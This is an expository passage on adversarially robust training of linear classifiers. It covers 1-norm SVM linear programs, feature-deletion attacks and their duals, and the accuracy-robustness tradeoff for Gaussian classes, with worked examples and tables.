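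Mangasarian later argued that the missing limit does no harm. A misclassified example's hinge loss, divided by the norm of $w$, is its distance from the plane where its margin would be 1. The gap between the planes with scores +1 and −1 is 2 divided by the same norm. Dividing the total distance by the gap cancels the norm and leaves half the total hinge loss. Minimizing the hinge loss alone therefore already balances errors against the width of the gap, whichever norm measures the distances. This argument doesn't help on separable data, where scaling up any separator far enough makes the ratio zero.

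The 1-norm support vector machine limits the weights by minimizing the hinge loss plus a multiple of $\|w\|_1$, or equivalently the hinge loss subject to $\|w\|_1 \le W$. The constrained form is the robust training problem with ε = 0. El Ghaoui's program for the largest separable cubes is the special case in which every hinge loss must be zero.

An l1 limit tends to set many weights to exactly zero. In *1-norm Support Vector Machines*, Zhu, Rosset and colleagues trained a classifier with this limit on 38 leukemia samples, each with 7,129 gene measurements. The classifier used 17 genes and misclassified 2 of 34 test samples, about the same error rate as two methods that selected genes in a separate step. They also showed that the optimal weights change piecewise linearly as the limit increases. An algorithm can therefore start with a limit of zero, compute the points where the direction of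 change switches, and obtain the solutions for all limits in one run. The leukemia data had 104 such points.

*Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors* (Trafalis and Alwazzi, 2003) uses robust optimization to study how stable the solution of a linear-programming SVM is when the inputs contain bounded errors.

### An attacker who deletes features

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) modelled an attacker in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*. They considered spam filtering, where spammers adapt to the filter, and medical diagnosis, where a new patient may lack some of the test results that the training patients had. In the simplest case, the attacker sees the classifier and sets at most $k$ of each input's $d$ features to zero. More generally, each feature has an importance value, and the attacker may delete any set of features whose total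 value stays within a limit.

Their program minimizes the average slack $t_i \ge 0$ subject to $\|w\|_\infty \le C$ and

$$y_i\Bigl(b + \sum_{j \in J} w_j x_{ij}\Bigr) \ \ge\ \frac{|J|}{d-k} - t_i$$

for every example $i$ and every set $J$ of at least $d-k$ surviving features. The required margin is 1 after the worst permitted deletion and rises in proportion when more features survive. With 784 features and $k = 10$, there are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to delete exactly ten, so nobody could write out all the constraints.

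Dekel and colleagues avoid this by treating the attacker's choice as a small optimization problem. For a fixed classifier and example, let $\tau_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ survives and 0 if it does not. The attacker minimizes a linear function of the $\tau_j$. Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 makes this problem a linear program, and duality replaces its minimum with the maximum of another linear program. The minimum is then at least $-t_i$ exactly when some feasible choice of the new variables gives a value of at least $-t_i$, so the learner's linear program can include those variables. The resulting program is exact when each importance value is 0 or 1. For other values, and inputs of norm at most 1, the program's optimal loss exceeds the true optimum by at most $C$.

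This formulation needs a separate set of new variables for each example. With 10,000 examples and 784 features, the program has about 7.9 million variables. General-purpose solvers did not handle it efficiently, so the researchers designed an interior-point method whose running time grows linearly with the number of examples and quadratically with the number of features.

The limit on the l-infinity norm of the weights is meant to produce dense classifiers, which spread the weight over many features. Suppose two features both equal the label. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) each give a margin of 1, but deleting the first feature lowers the margin to 0 for (1, 0) and to 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). The worst-case l-infinity shift of a given size lowers both margins equally, because both weight vectors have l1 norm 1. Sparse weights therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to deletion but not,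 in themselves, to small shifts of every feature.

Dekel and colleagues also treat corrupted features, but their attacker chooses only which features to corrupt, and the corrupted values come from random noise with mean zero. If weights and noise lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker corrupts 100 features, the noise does at most 30.3 in harm with probability at least 99%. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent variables strays from its mean. An attacker who also chose the values could do 100 in harm, so their guarantee for corruption does not cover worst-case values.

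### The program for an l-infinity attack

The worst l-infinity shift lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the robust training problem with an l1 budget is

$$\min_{b,\ \|w\|_1 \le W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\bigr).$$

Two standard substitutions make it linear. A slack variable $t_i$ stands for the loss on example $i$, and the difference of two non-negative vectors, $w = u - v$, stands for the weights:

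$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t_i \ \ge\ 1 - y_i(\langle u - v,\ x_i\rangle + b) + \varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^d (u_j + v_j), \quad i = 1,\dots,n,\\
& \sum_{j=1}^d (u_j + v_j) \le W,\\
& u,\ v,\ t \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Although the constraints allow each $t_i$ to exceed both of its lower bounds, minimizing the objective reduces it to the larger of the two, which is the robust hinge loss.

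Many pairs $(u, v)$ give the same $w$, and $\sum_j (u_j + v_j)$ can be larger than $\|w\|_1$, so the split needs a proof. For any $w$ within the budget, we can put its positive entries in $u$ and the absolute values of its negative entries in $v$. Then $u_j + v_j = |w_j|$ for every $j$, so the program can reach the robust risk of $w$. Conversely, for any permitted $u$ and $v$, the vector $w = u - v$ is within the budget because $|u_j - v_j| \le u_j + v_j$, and its robust loss on each example is at most $t_i$. The two problems therefore have the same minimum, and any optimal pair $(u, v)$ gives an optimal weight vector $u - v$.

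The proof works because the norm term can only increase the loss. If $\varepsilon\sum_j(u_j + v_j)$ entered with a minus sign, the solver could lower the loss by raising $u_j$ and $v_j$ by the same amount, without changing the classifier.

We can also obtain $u$ and $v$ from the method of Dekel and colleagues. The attacker minimizes $y\langle w, \delta\rangle$ subject to $-\varepsilon \le \delta_j \le \varepsilon$, and the dual of this program has one non-negative variable for each of the $2d$ bounds. These variables are $u$ and $v$ for label +1, and they swap places for label −1, which leaves their sum unchanged. All the examples can therefore share one copy of $u$ and $v$, whereas the worst deletion depends on the input, so each example needs its own copy of the dual variables.

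The program has $2d + n + 1$ variables and $n + 1$ inequalities, not counting the sign conditions. With 784 features and 10,000 examples, it has 11,569 variables and 10,001 inequalities.

The number of nonzero coefficients also affects speed. In document classification, the vocabulary may have 50,000 words while a document contains only 100 of them. The program above multiplies every $u_j$ and $v_j$ by $\varepsilon$, so each example's inequality has about 100,000 nonzero coefficients. We can reduce this to about 200 by adding a variable $s$, requiring $\sum_j (u_j + v_j) \le s \le W$, and writing $\varepsilon s$ in place of $\varepsilon \sum_j (u_j + v_j)$ in each example's inequality.

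### The dual and its multipliers

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose optimal value is the same. Here it has one multiplier $\alpha_i$ for each example and one multiplier μ for the budget:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i - W\mu\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i y_i x_{ij}\Bigr| \ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i + \mu, \quad j = 1,\dots,d,\\
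& \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i y_i = 0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \tfrac1n, \qquad \mu \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

To derive it, multiply the inequality for example $i$ by $\alpha_i$ and add up all $n$ of them. Write $A = \sum_i \alpha_i$ and $S = \sum_j (u_j + v_j)$. The bias cancels because $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$, which leaves

$$A \ \le\ \sum_i \alpha_i t_i + \sum_j (u_j - v_j)\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_{ij} - \varepsilon A S.$$

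The first sum on the right is at most the average of the $t_i$, and the second is at most $(\varepsilon A + \mu)S$. Since $S \le W$, the right-hand side is at most the average loss plus $W\mu$. Any permitted multipliers therefore give the lower bound $A - W\mu$ on the robust risk of every classifier within the budget. By the duality theorem, the best such bound equals the lowest risk. So a solver that returns both the optimal classifier and the optimal multipliers also returns a proof that no classifier within the budget has lower robust risk.

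Dedieu and Mazumder (2019), in *Solving large-scale L1-regularized SVMs and cousins*, give the dual of the ordinary 1-norm SVM and describe how each training example's multiplier $\alpha_i$ depends on its margin. The same conditions hold here with the worst-case margin in place of the ordinary margin. If an example's worst-case margin exceeds 1, then $\alpha_i = 0$, and removing the example would not change the solution. If the worst-case margin is below 1, $\alpha_i$ takes its maximum value, $1/n$. It can lie between 0 and $1/n$ only if the worst-case margin is exactly 1.

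The multipliers also measure how the lowest risk changes with small changes in the problem, as long as both programs have unique optimal solutions. The lowest risk falls at rate μ as the budget grows and rises at rate $A\|w\|_1$ as the attack radius grows.

The constraint for feature $j$ determines which features the classifier uses. Because $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$, each class receives half of the total multiplier weight $A$. We can therefore use the $\alpha_i$ to form a weighted mean of each class, and the constraint becomes

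$$|\text{mean}^+_j - \text{mean}^-_j| \ \le\ 2\varepsilon + \frac{2\mu}{A}.$$

A feature can have a nonzero weight only if the two sides are equal. The classifier therefore ignores every feature on which the weighted class means differ by less than 2ε. An attacker could close such a gap by moving each class ε toward the other.

According to Dedieu and Mazumder, commercial linear programming software works very well on small and moderate 1-norm SVMs but has difficulty once the number of examples or features reaches about ten thousand. For problems with many features, they use column generation, which solves the program with a small set of features and then adds the features whose dual constraints the solution violates. They apply it to problems with a few hundred examples and up to about a million features. For problems with many examples and few features, they start with a subset of the examples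 and add the left-out examples with a margin below 1.

Both methods also apply to the robust program. An omitted feature enters the program when $|\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_{ij}|$ exceeds $\varepsilon A + \mu$, and an omitted example enters when its worst-case margin is below 1.

### Which norms give a linear program

The attack norm determines the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_{q^*}$ inside the loss, and the weight norm determines the constraint on $\|w\|_p$. Both norms must be piecewise linear for the problem to be a linear program. The l1 and l-infinity norms are piecewise linear, but the l2 norm is not.

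| Attack norm $q$ | Penalty inside the loss | l1 budget | l2 budget | l-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | LP | SOCP | LP |
| l2 | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ | SOCP | SOCP | SOCP |
| l1 | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | LP | SOCP | LP |

An l-infinity norm needs only one extra variable $s$ and the inequalities $-s \le w_j \le s$. An l2 norm needs the second-order cone constraint $\|w\|_2 \le s$. The same norm appears in every example's loss, so one cone is enough for the penalty, and the other constraints stay linear. When the attack norm is l-infinity or l1, adding the squared l2 norm to the objective, as the standard SVM does, instead of bounding the l2 norm gives a quadratic program.

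*Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* derives the same two kinds of program for SVMs whose training inputs contain bounded errors, for both separable and non-separable data. Norms with other exponents lead to cones of order $p$. *A p-norm discrimination model for two linearly inseparable sets*, which generalizes Bennett and Mangasarian's program, approximates these cones with polyhedra.

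The choice of budget can make the problem easier to solve, but it also changes which classifier is optimal and sometimes determines whether robust training affects the direction of the boundary.

### When the optimal weights are zero

A strong enough attacker makes it optimal to ignore the input altogether. Without a bias, the point where this happens has a simple formula. Let

$$g = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

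be the average of the training inputs after we flip the sign of those with label −1. Then $w = 0$ minimizes the robust risk exactly when $|g_j| \le \varepsilon$ for every coordinate $j$.

At $w = 0$ all margins are zero and the risk is 1. Since $\max(0, z) \ge z$, the robust risk of any other $w$ is at least

$$1 - \langle w, g\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \ \ge\ 1 + (\varepsilon - \|g\|_\infty)\|w\|_1,$$

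where the second step is Hölder's inequality. If $\|g\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, no $w$ has a risk below 1. If instead $|g_j| > \varepsilon$ for some $j$, give that feature a small weight $r$ with the sign of $g_j$ and set the others to zero. For small enough $r$, every worst-case margin stays below 1, so no loss reaches the flat part of the hinge, and the risk is $1 - r(|g_j| - \varepsilon)$, which is less than 1.

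This condition does not depend on the budget, as long as the budget is positive, because only weights near zero matter. For a general attack norm, the condition becomes $\|g\|_q \le \varepsilon$, which means the attacker must be able to move the average $g$ to the origin.

When the data have many weak features, zero weights become optimal at a small ε. For example, if each of 784 features has $g_j = 0.05$, ordinary training may combine them into an accurate classifier, but robust training can do no better than zero weights once ε reaches 0.05. This cannot happen at any ε for which the data are robustly separable. If some $w$ gives every example a positive worst-case margin, then averaging the margins gives $\langle w, g\rangle > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which requires $\|g\|_\infty > \varepsilon$.

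With a bias, the classifier can fall back on predicting the more common label, and zero weights become optimal more easily. Mangasarian characterized this case for ordinary training. The dual extends his condition to ε > 0. Suppose the negative class is no larger than the positive one and has $n_-$ examples. Zero weights are optimal exactly when there are numbers $c_i$ between 0 and 1, one for each positive example and adding up to $n_-$, for which

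$$\Bigl|\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{y_i=+1} c_i x_{ij} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{y_i=-1} x_{ij}\Bigr| \ \le\ 2\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } j.$$

With classes of equal size, every $c_i$ must be 1, and the condition compares the two class means. Unequal classes allow more choices of the $c_i$. Mangasarian gives a one-feature example with negative inputs at 1 and 2 and positive inputs at −1, 0 and 4. The positive inputs −1 and 4 have the same sum as the two negative inputs, so even ordinary training returns only $w = 0$. Bennett and Mangasarian avoid this by weighting by class size, which makes zero optimal only if the ordinary class means, here 1 and 1.5, are within 2ε of each other. The classifier therefore keeps a nonzero weight until ε reaches 0.25.

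Zero weights can minimize the loss even when another classifier is more accurate. Mangasarian's other example has four points, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) positive and (1, 0) and (0, 1) negative, so both class means are (0.5, 0.5). In ordinary training, the weights (−2, −2) with bias 1 classify three of the four points correctly, but the fourth has a margin of −3, and its large loss raises the total to that of zero weights. For any ε > 0, zero weights have the lower loss, even though an attacker with ε below 0.25 cannot flip any of the three correct predictions.

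### Robust training as a larger required margin

With an l1 budget, the attack changes less than the program suggests. Suppose that an optimal robust classifier uses the whole budget, so that $\|w\|_1 = W$. Its robust loss on an example with clean margin $m$ is then

$$\max(0,\ 1 + \varepsilon W - m),$$

the ordinary hinge loss with a required margin of $1 + \varepsilon W$ instead of 1. For classifiers that use less than the whole budget, this expression is at least as large as the robust loss. Replacing the robust loss with it therefore cannot make any other classifier look better than it is, and the robust optimum still minimizes the new objective. Conversely, every minimizer of the new objective is also optimal for robust training. When the l1 budget binds, the learner can train an ordinary classifier with required margin $1 + \varepsilon W$ and leave the attacker out of the program.

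We can restore the required margin to 1 by dividing $w$ and $b$ by $1 + \varepsilon W$. This makes the problem an ordinary 1-norm SVM with the smaller budget

$$W' = \frac{W}{1 + \varepsilon W}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac1{W'} = \frac1W + \varepsilon.$$

In the second form, $1/W$ is the minimum l-infinity distance from the boundary at which a point can have zero loss in ordinary training. The attack raises this minimum to $1/W + ε$. With $W = 10$ and ε = 0.1, the minimum is 0.2, or 1/5, so robust training finds the same boundaries as ordinary training with a budget of 5.

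The argument also covers a robust optimum whose l1 norm $s$ is positive but below $W$. Such a classifier remains optimal if we lower the budget to $s$, and that budget binds. So every nonzero classifier that robust training with an l1 budget can return is, up to scaling, also optimal for an ordinary 1-norm SVM with a smaller budget. Trying all budgets of the ordinary SVM, for instance with the path algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, therefore finds the same decision boundaries, apart from ties. Solving the robust program selects the one that suits a given ε.

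This relies on the budget and the penalty using the same norm, so it also holds for an l2 attack with an l2 budget. Scaling also makes a parameter redundant in the deletion problem. Dekel and Shamir's 2008 conference paper, which has the same title as the journal article, had a separate parameter for the required margin, but only the ratio of the weight limit to this margin affects the boundary. The 2009 version fixes the margin at 1. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* similarly replaces the actual norm with a fixed bound in its linear program.

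### A two-point example

In a small case, a linear classifier with no bias is trained on two examples under an l-infinity attack. Multiplying each input by its label gives the points (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.4). The first feature is strong on the first example and weak on the second, and the second feature helps only on the second example. The average of the two points is $g = (0.6, 0.2)$.

Suppose first that each weight may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, an l-infinity budget of 1. The margins are $w_1$ and $0.2w_1 + 0.4w_2$, and neither can exceed 1. Both examples therefore stay on the sloping part of the hinge, and the robust risk is

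$$1 - 0.6w_1 - 0.2w_2 + \varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|).$$

Each weight can now be optimized separately. Each unit of $w_1$ improves the objective by 0.6 and worsens it by ε, while each unit of $w_2$ improves it by 0.2 and worsens it by ε. The optimum is (1, 1) for ε below 0.2, (1, 0) for ε between 0.2 and 0.6, and (0, 0) for ε above 0.6. At exactly 0.2, every $w_2$ between 0 and 1 is equally good.

At ε = 0.3, robust training does change the direction of the boundary. The weights (1, 0) have losses of 0.3 and 1.1 on the two examples, for a robust risk of 0.7, while the non-robust solution (1, 1) has losses of 0.6 and 1.0, for a robust risk of 0.8. An ordinary SVM with l-infinity-bounded weights would not reliably find (1, 0) at any bound. For bounds up to 5/3, its only solution has two equal weights, and for larger bounds many different weight vectors reach zero loss.

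The two features share an l1 budget of 1, and the first gets all of it because its average is larger. The optimum is therefore (1, 0) for every ε below 0.6, including ε = 0. We can confirm this with the dual. Without a bias, the condition $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$ disappears, and we can set both $\alpha_i$ to 1/2 and μ to 0.6 − ε. The lower bound is then 1 − (0.6 − ε) = 0.4 + ε, which equals the robust risk of (1, 0). At ε = 0.3, μ is 0.3, so raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 should lower the risk by 0.03. The weights (1.1, 0) do have a risk of 0.67, down from 0.7.

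With an l2 budget of 1, the weights change gradually as ε grows. The learner maximizes $\langle w, g\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ within the unit disc. For ε below 0.6, the solution subtracts ε from each coordinate of $g$ and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called soft-thresholding, then rescales the vector to length 1. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that soft-thresholding the class mean also gives the optimal linear classifier on certain Gaussian data.

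| Budget of 1 in | Optimum at ε = 0 | Optimum at ε = 0.1 | Optimum at ε = 0.3 | Robust risk at ε = 0.3 | Risk of the ε = 0 solution at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| l2 | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.98, 0.20) | (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| l1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In all three cases, the optimum at ε = 0.3 is (1, 0), although the attacker can still flip its prediction on the second example, where the worst-case margin is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The two points are robustly separable at this radius. For example, the weights (0.6, 1) have worst-case margins of 0.12 and 0.04. These weights exceed the l1 and l2 budgets but satisfy the limit of 1 on each weight. Even under that limit, the program chooses (1, 0), because its robust risk is 0.7, compared with 0.92 for (0.6, 1). If we raise the limit on each weight to 20, the program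 can use (10, 20), which gives both examples a worst-case margin of exactly 1 and reduces the robust risk to zero.

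## What robustness costs when the data distribution is known, 2018 to 2021

Robust training usually makes a classifier somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. With real data, we cannot tell how much of this loss is avoidable, because nobody knows the best possible classifier. Researchers therefore studied artificial data with a known distribution, most often two Gaussian classes, for which exact formulas give the best ordinary and robust classifiers. They examined how many extra training examples robust learning needs and how much accuracy a robust classifier loses even with unlimited data.

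### Two Gaussian classes

In the basic model, each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is $x = y\mu + \sigma z$, where the $d$ coordinates of $z$ are independent standard normal variables. Inputs labeled +1 scatter around $\mu$, and those labeled −1 scatter around $-\mu$. Feature $j$ is more informative about the label when $|\mu_j|$ is larger, and gives no information about it when $\mu_j = 0$.

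For a classifier without a bias, the clean margin is a normal variable with mean $\langle w, \mu\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An l-infinity attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so

$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\langle w, \mu\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error, which is lowest when $w$ points along μ.

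### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many training examples ordinary and robust learning need in this model. They set $\|\mu\|_2 = \sqrt d$, so that a typical coordinate of μ has size about 1, and let σ be at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single example $(x, y)$ is then enough for ordinary learning, because the weights $w = yx$ have an error of at most 1% with high probability.

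The same weights also resist an attacker with ε up to $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$. For larger ε, up to 1/4, using the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples as the weights gives a robust error of at most 1% if $n$ is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

The error formula explains the difference. Noise in the estimated weights largely cancels in $\langle w, \mu\rangle$, but it adds up in $\|w\|_1$ because absolute values are never negative. Suppose $d$ = 10,000, every $\mu_j$ is 1 and σ = 5. With one training example, $\langle w, \mu\rangle$ is about 10,000 and the ordinary error is below 0.01%. But $\|w\|_1$ is about 41,000, so an attacker with ε = 0.25 lowers every margin by about 10,200, and the robust error is around 50%, about the same as always predicting one label.

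Averaging three examples brings the robust error in this case below 1%, so robustness requires few extra examples here, but the number grows with the dimension. With 100 million features and σ = 50, averaging requires about 117 examples, while ordinary learning still requires one.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, even if it produces nonlinear classifiers. They drew μ from a standard normal distribution and set σ to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$.

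To see why, let $m$ be the best estimate of μ from the training examples. When the examples are few and noisy, its coordinates are small, about $\sqrt n/\sigma$ in size. If none exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given what the learner has seen, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The factor $\log d$ appears because the attacker needs the largest of the $d$ coordinates to stay below ε.

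The factor of $\sqrt d$ applies to this setting, where the classes are far enough apart that one example is enough for ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each agreeing with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples when ε is of order $d^{-1/4}$. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1 and needs no more data than ordinary learning, so the extra examples on such data are due to the restriction to linear classifiers.

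Not all of the extra examples need labels, either. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust risk into the ordinary error and a term for how often an attack changes the prediction. The second term does not depend on labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabeled inputs. With enough unlabeled inputs, robust learning in the Gaussian model becomes almost as easy as ordinary learning.

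Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, determined how fast a learned classifier can approach the lowest possible robust error. The smallest achievable gap between the classifier's robust error and that minimum is of order $e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$, up to a vanishing correction in the exponent, where $r$ is a signal-to-noise ratio adapted to the attack. They also designed an efficient estimator that achieves this rate.

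### Linear loss with bounded weights

With a known distribution we can leave sampling error aside and look at the optimum itself. The algebra is easiest for the linear loss, which is simply minus the margin. It differs from the hinge loss only by a constant as long as no margin exceeds 1, which was the situation in the two-point example with budgets of 1. Let μ now stand for the mean of $yx$ under any distribution, Gaussian or not. The learner maximizes the average worst-case margin,

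$$\max_{\|w\|_p \le W}\ \langle w, \mu\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The budget is essential here, because the linear loss has no lower limit. As in the two-point example, each unit of weight on feature $j$ gains at most $|\mu_j|$ and costs ε, so features with $|\mu_j|$ below ε get no weight under any budget. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, worked out what happens to the others:

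- With an l-infinity budget, the features do not compete, and each one with $|\mu_j| > \varepsilon$ gets the full weight $W$.
- With an l1 budget, the feature with the largest $|\mu_j|$ gets everything, provided it exceeds ε.
- With an l2 budget, the weights are proportional to $|\mu_j| - \varepsilon$, which is soft-thresholding.

For $p$ between 1 and infinity, the weights are proportional to $(|\mu_j| - \varepsilon)^{1/(p-1)}$. They are nearly equal when $p$ is large and concentrate on the strongest feature when $p$ is close to 1.

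In this example, μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.05), ε = 0.1 and $W$ = 1. The last two columns of the table are for Gaussian classes with σ = 0.3.

| Budget | Training | Weights | Mean clean margin | Mean worst-case margin | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | ordinary | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| l-infinity | robust | (1, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.0% | 7.9% |
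| l2 | ordinary | (0.95, 0.32, 0.08) | 0.634 | 0.500 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| l2 | robust | (0.98, 0.20, 0) | 0.628 | 0.510 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| l1 | both | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.3% | 4.8% |

Robust training with the l-infinity budget reduces both the mean clean margin and the clean error. The third feature has a little signal and as much noise as the others, so giving it full weight raises the average margin but also causes more mistakes. A higher linear loss on clean inputs therefore does not always mean lower accuracy.

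### When the robust and ordinary solutions coincide

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues derived the exact conditions under which robust training with the linear loss returns the ordinary solution. With an l1 budget, only the largest $|\mu_j|$ needs to be at least ε. With an l-infinity budget, every nonzero $|\mu_j|$ must be at least ε. For any $p$ in between, the nonzero $|\mu_j|$ must all be equal and at least ε.

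In the example, the l1 solutions coincide for every ε up to 0.6. The l-infinity solutions coincide only up to 0.05, and the l2 solutions differ for every positive ε.

The conditions also apply to training on a sample, with the average of $y_ix_i$ replacing μ, but the number of examples needed varies widely. Suppose all features lie between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.04. The bounds of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues guarantee with 95% probability that the l1 solutions coincide with 24 examples. For the l-infinity budget they require about 96,000, because the sample must be large enough to establish that the third feature's mean of 0.05 is above 0.04.

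### Classifiers with the fewest errors

Rescaling a linear classifier's weights and bias by the same positive factor does not change its robust error, so we can minimize that error without bounding the norm of the weights. For two Gaussian classes, we can find the minimum by considering an attacker who adds one fixed shift to every positive input and the opposite shift to every negative input. The shifted classes are still Gaussian, but their means are closer together. No classifier can have a lower robust error than the lowest ordinary error achievable on the shifted data.

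The most harmful shift of this kind moves the means as close together as ε allows. For an l-infinity attack and independent features with equal noise, this shift soft-thresholds μ, and a linear classifier with the soft-thresholded μ as its weights achieves the bound. Dobriban and colleagues showed that no other linear classifier does better. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues extended this result to nonlinear classifiers by adapting a proof by Dan and colleagues. The adapted proof also covers correlated features and unequal class sizes.

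An l2 attacker moves the two means straight toward each other. This shortens μ by ε without changing its direction, so the decision boundary stays where it was when the classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues concluded that balanced classes involve no tradeoff, because the classifier with the lowest standard error also has the lowest robust error.

For l-infinity attacks this is usually false. Soft-thresholding changes the direction of μ unless all its nonzero coordinates are equal in size, a condition that Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider unimaginable in practice. One exception is a mean with a single nonzero coordinate, for which Dobriban and colleagues note that their l2 results extend to l-infinity attacks.

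The lost accuracy can still be very small. In the table, the best ordinary and best robust classifiers overall are the two with an l2 budget, and their clean errors are 1.7% and 1.8%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that, for balanced classes and small enough ε, the increase in clean error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The constant depends on how unequal the features are, and it falls rapidly as the classes move apart. In the example, the theorem guarantees an increase of at most 0.6 percentage points, and the actual increase is 0.1. When robust training raises clean error much more than this on Gaussian-like data at small ε, the likely causes are too few examples or a poor training method.

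Robust error can be high even when the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is negligible. Suppose the 784 weak features from the earlier example, each with mean 0.05, have Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3. Equal weights then minimize both clean and robust error at every ε below 0.05, so there is no tradeoff. The clean error is below 0.001%, but at ε = 0.04 the robust error is 17.5%, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

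### Unequal class sizes

When one class is more common, the best classifier has a bias toward it, and robustness makes that bias stronger. Let π be the share of positive examples and σ = 1. Dobriban and colleagues showed that the classifier with the lowest robust error against an l2 attack predicts +1 when

$$\langle \mu, x\rangle\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\right) > \frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

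as long as $\varepsilon < \|\mu\|_2$. The attack weakens the evidence from the input but leaves the class proportions as they were, so the proportions count for more.

One example has $\|\mu\|_2 = 1$, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The threshold for $\langle\mu, x\rangle$ is 0.69 for the ordinary classifier and 1.39 for the robust one. The higher threshold raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. It also makes errors more common in the rarer, positive class, where the robust classifier misses 65% of clean inputs, compared with 38% for the ordinary one. Always predicting −1 has a robust error of 20%, which is only slightly worse than the robust classifier and better than the ordinary one.

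Ordinary classification becomes easier as one class becomes more common, because the class proportions help to predict the label. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that with a strong enough attacker, the best robust classifier can instead become less accurate on clean inputs at first. For one feature with μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the ordinary and robust classifiers both have a clean error of 15.9% when the classes are equal. If the positive share drops to 40%, the ordinary classifier's error falls to 15.4%, but the robust one's rises to 19.1%.

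With three classes, a robust classifier can also lose accuracy by ignoring one of them. Dobriban and colleagues showed that if one class's mean lies midway between the other two and that class is rare enough, the best linear rule against an l2 attack never predicts it. The middle class can be more common than in ordinary classification and still be ignored. A slight change in the class shares can also make the rule switch abruptly between ignoring the middle class and giving it a band more than 2ε wide.

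### Can more data widen the gap?

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers can grow, rather than shrink, as both see more data. They trained both classifiers on the same $n$ examples, with the linear loss and an l-infinity budget, and defined the gap as the difference between their expected losses on clean inputs.

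With one feature, the calculation is short. Let $\hat\mu$ be the average of $y_ix_i$ in the sample. Ordinary training gives the feature weight $W$ with the sign of $\hat\mu$. Robust training does the same if $|\hat\mu| > \varepsilon$, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. For μ > 0, the gap is therefore

$$W\mu\,\bigl[P(0 < \hat\mu < \varepsilon) - P(-\varepsilon < \hat\mu < 0)\bigr].$$

For $W$ = μ = 1 and σ = 2, the mean clean margins and the gaps are:

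| Examples | Ordinary margin | Robust margin, ε = 0.5 | Gap | Robust margin, ε = 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
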